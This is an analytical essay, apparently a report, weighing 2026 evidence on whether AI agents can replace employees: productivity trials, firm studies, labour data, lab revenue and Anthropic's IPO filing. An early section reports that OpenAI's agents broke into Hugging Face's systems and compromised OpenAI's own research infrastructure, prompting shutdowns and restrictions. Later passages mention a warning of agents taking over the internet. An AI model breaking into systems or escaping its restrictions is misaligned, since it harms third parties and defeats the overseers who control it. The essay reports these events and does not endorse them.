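Mowshowitz judges the same *AI 2027* scenario by how much AI speeds up research, and concludes that reality is several months ahead of it. Naam judges it by how long agents can work alone. Both could be right, because agents that fail when left alone can still make research much faster if people repair their failures quickly.

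### Limits on what agents may do

In 2026 the laboratories also had to limit their agents because of what the agents might do without permission. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that runs the isolated environments used in training, and later restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. On 7 August, after early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required the model to run in research environments with higher security.

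The following week, OpenAI's researchers gave Astra-class models 59% less computing power for this type of training. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the restrictions mostly changed which models the company trained. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist nevertheless hoped the whole industry would slow down. Amodei made a similar appeal in September.

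Researchers kept delegating work to agents, and the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. But OpenAI also had to put more people on safety and alignment, some of them new staff and others moved from other research. The working time it recorded for safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, and it grew faster after the Hugging Face attack.

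## What firms, developers and labour markets show

Most employers have neither OpenAI's budget for agents nor its researchers' skill at correcting the agents' work. The best evidence of what other people gain from AI comes from randomised trials, which assign AI at random to some people or tasks. With enough people or tasks, the groups with and without AI have similar shares of keen users and easy tasks, so any difference in their results comes from the AI. Such trials are slow to run, and most tested tools that are now outdated. Most also measure uplift, meaning how much AI helps people do their work, and an agent can greatly speed up an employee's work without being able to replace her.

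### Trials that assign AI by chance

The best-known trial had an unfavourable result for AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks on open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's models of the time.

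The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have expected to spend 91 minutes, believed afterwards that they had spent 96, and actually spent 143.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers complained that the AI didn't use what they had learned about the code over the years. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, and the models are long out of date. The finding about self-reports is less dated. Experts who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped them.

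METR (2026), which ran that trial, started another in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR distrusts these figures because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. For example, AI might cut the time for half of a programmer's tasks by 10% and for the other half by 60%. If all the tasks are equally long, AI saves her 35% overall, but the trial will measure a saving of 10% if she submits only the first half.

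The true gain was therefore probably larger than METR measured. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. These differences may help explain why METR's overall estimate was only 6%. One estimate in the reanalysis, 20%, rests on assumptions chosen to favour AI.

A much larger trial of an earlier kind of tool had a better result. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises it as an average gain of 26% among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. This fits the 2025 slowdown, since those 16 programmers also knew their code very well.

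Customers see every mistake an AI makes in customer service, whereas programmers can read its code before anyone else sees it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Of 647 support workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that answered standard queries while they dealt with the rest themselves. Only 5.8% of all the chats in the study were standard enough for the agent, and it finished 35% of those it handled without a person taking over, or about 2% of all chats (0.058 × 0.35).

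Chats became 3.2% shorter overall. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated chats eligible for the agent 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Even when the agent finished a chat alone, ratings were about 0.86 points below those of comparable chats with people. These customers seem to have got their answers but disliked how they got them. Ratings for the other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers could give them more attention.

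Supervision worked well when the agent met a technical problem it couldn't solve, but badly when the system called in a worker only after the customer had become frustrated. Chats handed over that late took 41% longer than comparable chats with people, and the workers wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. The agent is two years old, so its 35% figure is weak evidence about current products. But a firm that measured only the time per chat would have considered this rollout a success and missed the fall in ratings, which could happen with any agent.

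### A company that set out to double its output

Now that many programmers won't work without AI, researchers mostly have to compare people's output before and after they start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before merging.

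The company got there in the tenth month. Developers had submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025, and in April 2026 they submitted 44.3. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she adopted it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. The answer depends heavily on the details:

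| Estimate | Pull requests per developer, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw change, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Change within developers, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72 |
| The same, allowing for everything that affected all developers in a given month | 1.46 |
| Average effect of adoption, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 to 1.18, neither clearly different from no effect |
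| Immediate jump when a developer starts using AI | About 1.12 |

So the same company's records can support a claim of 14% or of 109%. He and his colleagues prefer a multiplier of 1.46, or a 46% increase, which seems sensible. The raw figure includes changes that had nothing to do with AI. The lowest estimates are probably too low, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a calendar effect, although developers were also using AI much more by then. Even 46% is closer to an upper bound than to an average across companies, since this company bought AI tools without a spending limit and had many new projects.

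The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months. Its cost per pull request rose more than tenfold but was still only about $19, excluding other tools and the developers' own time.

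The gain also varied with the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, which could be chance. An insurer with software from the 1990s would probably see a gain nearer 12%, unless newer models handle old code better.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, their own employer, in early 2026. Engineers who adopted Claude Code or a similar agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted for the four months of the study. These engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to those older tools. The engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, so the study was not randomised.

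### Where the gain goes between code and product

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and measured their output at each stage on the way to a finished product. It compared each developer with a similar one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

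| Stage | Output as a multiple of what it would have been |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Some of the loss at the top is only apparent, because lines of code are a poor measure of output. In a study by Becker and colleagues, programmers working on tasks defined beforehand wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI.

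The loss further down is real. Someone has to decide what to build, check the code, combine it with other people's work and judge whether the result is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate how well extra code can make up for a shortage of this human effort, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means hardly at all. A simple version of their model gives a feel for the number. If code *A* and human effort *H* matter equally at the start, output is

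*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When the amount of code and people's effort are both set at 1, output is 1. Doubling only the code raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. Doubling both code and effort doubles output. A manager who wants more releases therefore has to hire more people who can check and launch software, or let AI do that too.

The company that doubled its pull requests let AI do much of the checking. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. As a result, about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review (3.1 × 32/11). The share that people commented on also fell, from 39% to 21%, and many reviewers just clicked to approve.

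He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and bug fixes did not cluster after AI-written code. But it can take years for a firm to discover that nobody understands part of its software, and neither measure would detect that.

Lower review rates may also have more to do with particular people than with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the typical rate for those with traces of AI was eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it. A firm could respond by monitoring its heaviest users instead of restricting everyone.

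The last loss happens after release. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, with a sharp rise in two. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share had almost no users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have time for more. The data exclude software that firms write for themselves, such as a small program that matches supplier invoices for one finance department, and some of AI's most useful products could be of this kind.

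Agents have made writing code so easy that it is no longer the main constraint on output. This matters for comparing agents with employees because the work that now holds output back is largely the part of a developer's job that is hardest to write down as a task.

### Salesforce and Meta

Salesforce, which cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, is the usual example of a company where agents replaced staff. The documented fact is Marc Benioff's statement that agents made the cut possible. That doesn't show that agents do the work of 4,000 employees, though people often retell it as proof. A support department can also shrink because it leaves vacancies open, moves people elsewhere, receives fewer queries or lets customers wait longer.

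Alibaba's 2024 agent completed about 2% of the chats without human help, so agents of that generation could not have justified a cut like Benioff's. Later agents are much better, and a software company may get more standard questions than a shopping site. Still, customers' ratings and repeat contacts before and after the change would be stronger evidence than Benioff's headcount.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to an internal dashboard that ranked them, and that the top user averaged 281 billion. Fortune estimated that this person could have cost Meta over $1.4 million, based on a list price of $5 per million tokens, but Meta may have paid much less.

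Neither figure measures what Meta gained from using the tokens. Ranking employees by how much AI they use rewards them for using more of it, and an agent that repeats a failed step all night will raise its owner's rank.

### What firms and workers report

Surveys cover far more people than trials do, but they depend on what people believe. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. The difference makes sense, because people use AI for extra jobs, such as building an attractive dashboard, that they wouldn't have thought worth doing before.

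Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged themselves, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident both had overstated the value. The sample is also a poor guide to workers in general, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

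Company surveys suggest that use of agents is growing faster than profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. The effect itself may still have grown, because a firm that gained 1% last year and 5% this year is counted the same way in both years. But if agents had started to do the work of whole departments, more firms would probably have reported an effect by now.

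Averages also hide the firms where productivity fell, and two firms could get opposite results from the same agent. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites an August 2026 McKinsey study in which 25% of organisations reported that productivity had at least doubled and 30% reported that it had fallen.

The US Census Bureau asks a broader sample of firms whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of American firms to use AI. The question covers any kind of AI, so the share that give agents whole tasks must be smaller.

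Sceptics often cite the figure that 95% of company AI pilots fail. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026), for example, treats "the 95 percent enterprise pilot failure rate" as an established fact and offers an explanation for it. The figure means little without knowing what counted as failure. A pilot can fail to raise profits because the agent did bad work, but even a pilot with a capable agent can fail if staff ignore it or the firm measures the results too early.

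Companies also run pilots to find out what works, so most pilots should be expected to fail. If a firm runs nine pilots and each has an independent 5% chance of success, it has a 37% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁹). By coincidence, 37% of firms in McKinsey's survey report an effect on profit. A low success rate among pilots can therefore coexist with a much higher share of firms that have at least one success.

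The investment firm Apollo went further in October 2026 and claimed that there had been no payoff. That is too strong if it means no payoff for anyone, given the 37% and the measured gains in software, but it is much easier to defend as a claim about most firms or the whole economy.

### Young workers and everyone else

If agents were replacing employees on a large scale, fewer people would have jobs in the occupations where AI is most useful. The strongest sign of this is among young people. In a Stanford update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They see this gap as an exception to the overall lack of displacement.

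A 19% gap measures employment in exposed jobs relative to the comparison group, not the share of these people who lost their jobs. For instance, the gap would be 19% if employment fell by 6% in exposed jobs and grew by 16% in the comparison group (0.94/1.16 = 0.81). Much of the gap could also come from firms hiring fewer people rather than laying people off.

There are good reasons to suspect that AI is reducing demand for junior staff. They do more of the short, well-specified work that agents do best, and someone already checks their output. AI also lets senior people do small jobs they would once have delegated. In He and colleagues' study, managers had the largest increase in pull requests, about 86%, though most had written little code before. Managers who can quickly fix minor faults with an agent have less reason to hire junior developers.

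But firms that want to save money for any reason usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and that affects young workers first. If firms in the exposed occupations also had other reasons to save, part of the gap would have nothing to do with AI. And if AI helps junior developers most, as the trial of 4,867 developers suggests, each one produces more for the same wage, and a firm with plenty of work might instead hire more of them.

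The absence of a general effect on employment is evidence against mass replacement up to the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence about what agents can do, because employment would look the same whether agents could not do the work or firms had only just begun using them for it. The 55,000 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 were also far too few to show up in national employment figures.

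### Whether customers are paying for replacements

The laboratories' revenue suggests that customers find AI valuable. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. The Business Times reported over $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. A rise of about 75% in under seven weeks is hard to believe, so the two figures may measure different things. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July.

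Even the doubtful $70 billion is modest compared with what employers spend on staff. It would pay 700,000 employees $100,000 each. If agents cost a tenth as much as the employees they replaced, the same sum could pay for agents doing seven million jobs, but only if every customer were buying them to replace staff, and many customers are individuals with a ChatGPT subscription.

At the company that doubled its pull requests, spending on Claude Code per developer grew twentyfold in nine months. The company was buying assistance. It still had its developers, and more people than before were reviewing code. Anthropic's revenue would have grown just as rapidly if the company had dismissed half its developers. At Meta, some of the spending may have come from trial use or competition for a place in the ranking.

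Trial use can't explain everything. At Microsoft the gain in output lasted for four months, and in He and colleagues' study the gain grew the longer developers used AI. Firms also rarely increase spending twentyfold on a tool they are still unsure about. Growing revenue is therefore good evidence against Marcus's description of agents as mostly a dud, at least in programming. It would be evidence of replacement only if customers' payrolls shrank as their AI spending rose, without a drop in output or quality.

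### Why adoption and layoffs are poor measures of ability

Firms can be slow to adopt a tool that works. He and colleagues compare AI with the computers that companies bought between the 1970s and the 1990s, which raised productivity only after the companies reorganised work around them and trained their staff. At the company they studied, the doubling took each developer nine months of use, even though developers had unlimited access to the tools and senior management had ordered their use.

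Microsoft's rollout shows how much adoption depends on things other than quality. An engineer's odds of trying the company's own command-line agent were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it, even though everyone in the comparison had access to the same tool. Soon after the study ended, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw Claude Code from most of its engineers and move them to its own product, so Claude Code's user numbers there would have fallen sharply even if the agent had improved.

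Fast adoption can mislead in the same way. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt it. In such a firm, a survey will find that nearly everyone uses AI, including people who think it slows them down. (If the programmers in the 2025 trial are typical, it will also include people whom it slows down without their noticing.)

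Layoffs are also a poor test. A firm may cut staff before any agent has done their job, because it expects agents to do the work next year or because it needs the money for AI. Or, like the firm with three clerks, it may need fewer people because agents do many of their tasks, even though no agent could do a whole job.

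## What each side stands to gain, and how that shapes its evidence

Anthropic gains if people believe that Claude writes over 80% of its code, and Gary Marcus may gain readers if they doubt it, but neither motive shows whether the figure is right. Knowing who benefits from a number does help a reader decide what to check. If whoever benefits also chose the measure, the period and the examples, other choices might have given a different impression.

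### What laboratories gain from confident forecasts

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to staff. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so the valuation was about 22 times annualised revenue (1,500 / (4 × 16.96)). Buyers were mostly paying for future growth, much of which depends on agents taking over more work.

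Anthropic needs the growth too. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026) reports that 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use. A manager who believes an agent can reconcile all of March's invoices will buy more use than one who only wants a rough draft. Many of the company's costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes. The danger is not immediate, since Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September.

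Forecasts also help with recruitment. *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that top researchers demand offers worth millions of dollars, and an offer that includes shares is more attractive to someone who expects the company to transform office work. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). The founders may have to wait up to a year. Jack Clark, one of the founders, has forecast systems that match Nobel Prize winners by early 2027, possibly before he can sell. A conspicuous failure could therefore cost him money, which gives him some reason to be careful.

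METR's favourable finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came out two weeks before the share sale. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the study as commissioned by Anthropic. Anthropic did not pay for the result, but it decided which evidence to remove from the published version.

OpenAI also raised about $11 billion in early November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* (2026). That month it published its second report on how much research its agents do. Altman has ruled out a public share sale before 2027. OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, so only Anthropic's can be compared with what its executives say in public.

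### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing. The State of AI argues that this candour deserves more weight than the company's earlier warnings, which helped to sell Claude as the product of a safety-conscious laboratory. A company is legally liable for what it tells investors. But liability also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, points out that long lists are common. A risk's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is. Passages in which the company qualifies a claim it makes elsewhere are more informative.

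Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that Claude has had "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", but also that the company does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates, as IBTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* notes. The caution was justified, because quarterly growth had just fallen from 145% to 45%. Anthropic also cited an estimate that AI's economic impact will total $22.5 trillion by 2031 and suggested that this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

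Anthropic wrote in June that AI able to build its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The amended filing of 2 November is more guarded. In it, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for AI that greatly accelerates progress, but that no current model had crossed it. *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* (2026) reports that the company also did not expect to be able to let Claude develop new frontier models safely without substantial human oversight. These statements do not contradict the June essay, in which Anthropic also conceded "We are not there yet". But they describe an agent that needs a supervisor, which an investor who had heard only the forecasts might not have expected.

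The comparison is most awkward for Anthropic on the pace of development. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic could keep Amodei's promise and still follow this plan by delaying an unsafe model without slowing research in general. If a rival launched a model during such a delay, Anthropic's response would show how firm the promise is.

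### Forecasts that hurt the people who make them

Executives also make forecasts that do not please investors. Amodei has warned of heavy job losses, and Anthropic's prospectus mentions economic disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Such warnings make regulation more likely and the company unpopular. But they also advertise the product, because an employer who hears that AI will replace office staff may want to buy it. They are therefore weak evidence that the speaker is forecasting against his own interest.

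The calls to slow development are stronger evidence. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so a long delay would be expensive. Few chief executives would choose to warn of AI's dangers two months before selling shares, but Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

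Anthropic told investors that its public positions could also lead to investigations, lost government contracts and visa problems for its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its tools.

A cynic can still find a selfish explanation, since an industry-wide slowdown would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Amodei pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his company's costly decisions, in an exchange Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If people take a confident forecast as proof of greed and an alarming one as proof of clever marketing, they can explain anything an executive might say by motive, so checking the forecast is more useful.

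### What sceptics gain

The sceptics have much less money at stake. Marcus ends his essay on agents by telling readers that he has "steered you well" and asking them to subscribe, and his biography mentions six books and a machine-learning company that he sold to Uber. His reputation also depends on his long-standing claim that language models would hit a wall. If agents based on them become reliable, he will have been wrong about the main subject of his public career.

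He also favours a rival research programme, neurosymbolic AI, which he calls "wildly underfunded". The failure of today's agents is his best argument for moving money into it. The argument may still be right, but those failures do not show that neurosymbolic agents would do better.

Ramez Naam also asks his readers for paid subscriptions, and a newsletter that contradicts famous charts attracts attention. However, he did several things that a writer who only wanted to win the argument would have had no reason to do. His adjustments to OpenAI's success rates lengthened its agents' time horizon, which weakened his own case. He also praised the forecasters he was criticising and asked Anthropic for data that might prove him wrong.

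Andrej Karpathy, who has been on both sides of the debate, works at Anthropic and probably holds its shares. That makes any praise of agents since he joined somewhat weaker evidence, but it is no reason to discount his change of mind, which came earlier.

### What test makers gain

Scale AI, which helped to build the Remote Labor Index, sells training data to laboratories. Mercor and Handshake sell them the work of professionals. If models fail a test of freelance design or legal work, the laboratories have a reason to buy more examples of that work, so a low score can help the test maker sell its product. A fast rise afterwards also helps sales, because it suggests that such data works.

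The failures are real despite this motive. The prongs on Fable 5's engagement ring were carelessly made, whoever chose the project. But the motive is a reason to look at how the makers selected the tasks. The Remote Labor Index left out writing projects, and GDPx looked for tasks that models usually fail. Both choices have a sensible purpose, but they lower the scores.

The Center for AI Safety, the other maker of the Remote Labor Index, exists to reduce the dangers of AI, and its warnings seem more urgent if agents are improving quickly. The index is probably more trustworthy than a test made by either organisation alone, because one can profit from low scores and the other's cause benefits from rising ones.

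OpenAI gains from high scores on GDPval, its own test, but it reported that Claude beat its models and that GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were shorter. It has been less open about the newer version, for which it published improvements but not scores.

The non-profit testers also have interests. METR needs the laboratories' cooperation to study unreleased models, which could make it reluctant to offend them. Epoch AI's staff were judging whether agents could do their own jobs, which may have made them quick to find faults.

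### How each side chooses its evidence

Laboratories tend to cite trends, best cases and their own use of agents. Anthropic reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before, which can also be true but makes a weaker headline.

As its best case, Anthropic described how Fable 5.2 built a working operating system in eight days by coordinating more than 1,000 subagents. Hindustan Times repeated this account in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, about two weeks before Anthropic's share sale.

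Sceptics prefer to cite absolute levels of performance, failures and profits. Marcus quoted failure rates of 70% on some tasks in TheAgentCompany. The best agent around that time completed 30% of the tasks, up from 24% in the first round, so a laboratory could have called the same performance a 25% improvement. He also cited a Reddit post and a user on X who could find no use for ChatGPT agent. These complaints are real, but satisfied users have less reason to post.

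Profit figures are even easier to cherry-pick. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about $80 billion, but about $72 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, or a profit of roughly $1.8 billion by the adjusted margin of 11% that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. A sceptic will cite the losses and an investor the adjusted profit, but neither measures whether agents can do an employee's work, such as reconciling invoices.

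### One result, told both ways

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. A laboratory would point out that this is more than a sixfold rise in nine months. A sceptic would answer that agents still failed 84% of projects, down from 97.5%. Each description is accurate, and each encourages a different forecast:

| If this continued every nine months | Half of projects | Nine in ten projects |
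| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate multiplies by 6.3 | January 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| Odds of success multiply by 7.3 | March 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Success rate rises by 13.3 points | June 2028 | September 2030 |

The first line cannot continue past April 2027, when the rate would pass 100%. The odds have no upper limit, so the middle line is the most natural way to extend the trend. But two scores are not enough to show which line is right, and all three forecasts assume the test makers will keep improving the harness as much as they did between the two dates.

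The sixfold rise also depends on a very small starting number, the six projects Manus completed in 2025. If Manus had completed ten, Fable 5's 38 would be less than a fourfold rise, although the gain in percentage points would hardly change. The sceptic's 84% would have sounded almost as bad at any point in the period, which makes most of the improvement hard to see.

A sceptic who prefers profits as evidence would look at costs. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent the full budget every time, each accepted deliverable cost about $950 (150/0.158), more than the roughly $630 that the freelancers received on average. Actual spending may have been lower, and prices for a given level of ability tend to fall, so this argument applies to July 2026 rather than to agents in general.

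### Checks that work against both biases

Human judges are a good safeguard against work that only looks finished, as the automated judge's inflated scores on the Remote Labor Index showed. But people have biases too, so it helps if they don't know whose work they are judging. Unlike GDPval's graders, the judges on the Remote Labor Index did not work blind, so a blind comparison on part of that test would be worthwhile.

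Keeping tasks private prevents a laboratory from training its models on the answers. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, whereas anyone can study the 220 public tasks in GDPval. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding badly written tasks. Publishing a small sample, as the index does, is a reasonable compromise.

Forecasts are harder to reinterpret afterwards if they include a date and a probability. Marcus wrote that there was no "chance in hell" of Anthropic meeting its financial projections, and Mowshowitz offered to bet against anyone who would give odds to match that confidence. Reading the phrase as a 1% chance would give a Brier penalty of 0.98 if Anthropic succeeded and 0.0001 if it failed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave probabilities for his three tasks before he knew the outcome, so anyone can score him at the end of 2026.

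Both sides also need to publish the results that do not suit them. OpenAI did so by reporting how badly its agents performed on inference and serving code, and Epoch by disclosing that it had dropped a charting task as too easy. Anthropic has not reported how many projects the size of the eight-day operating system its engineers have given to Fable 5.2, including those that failed.
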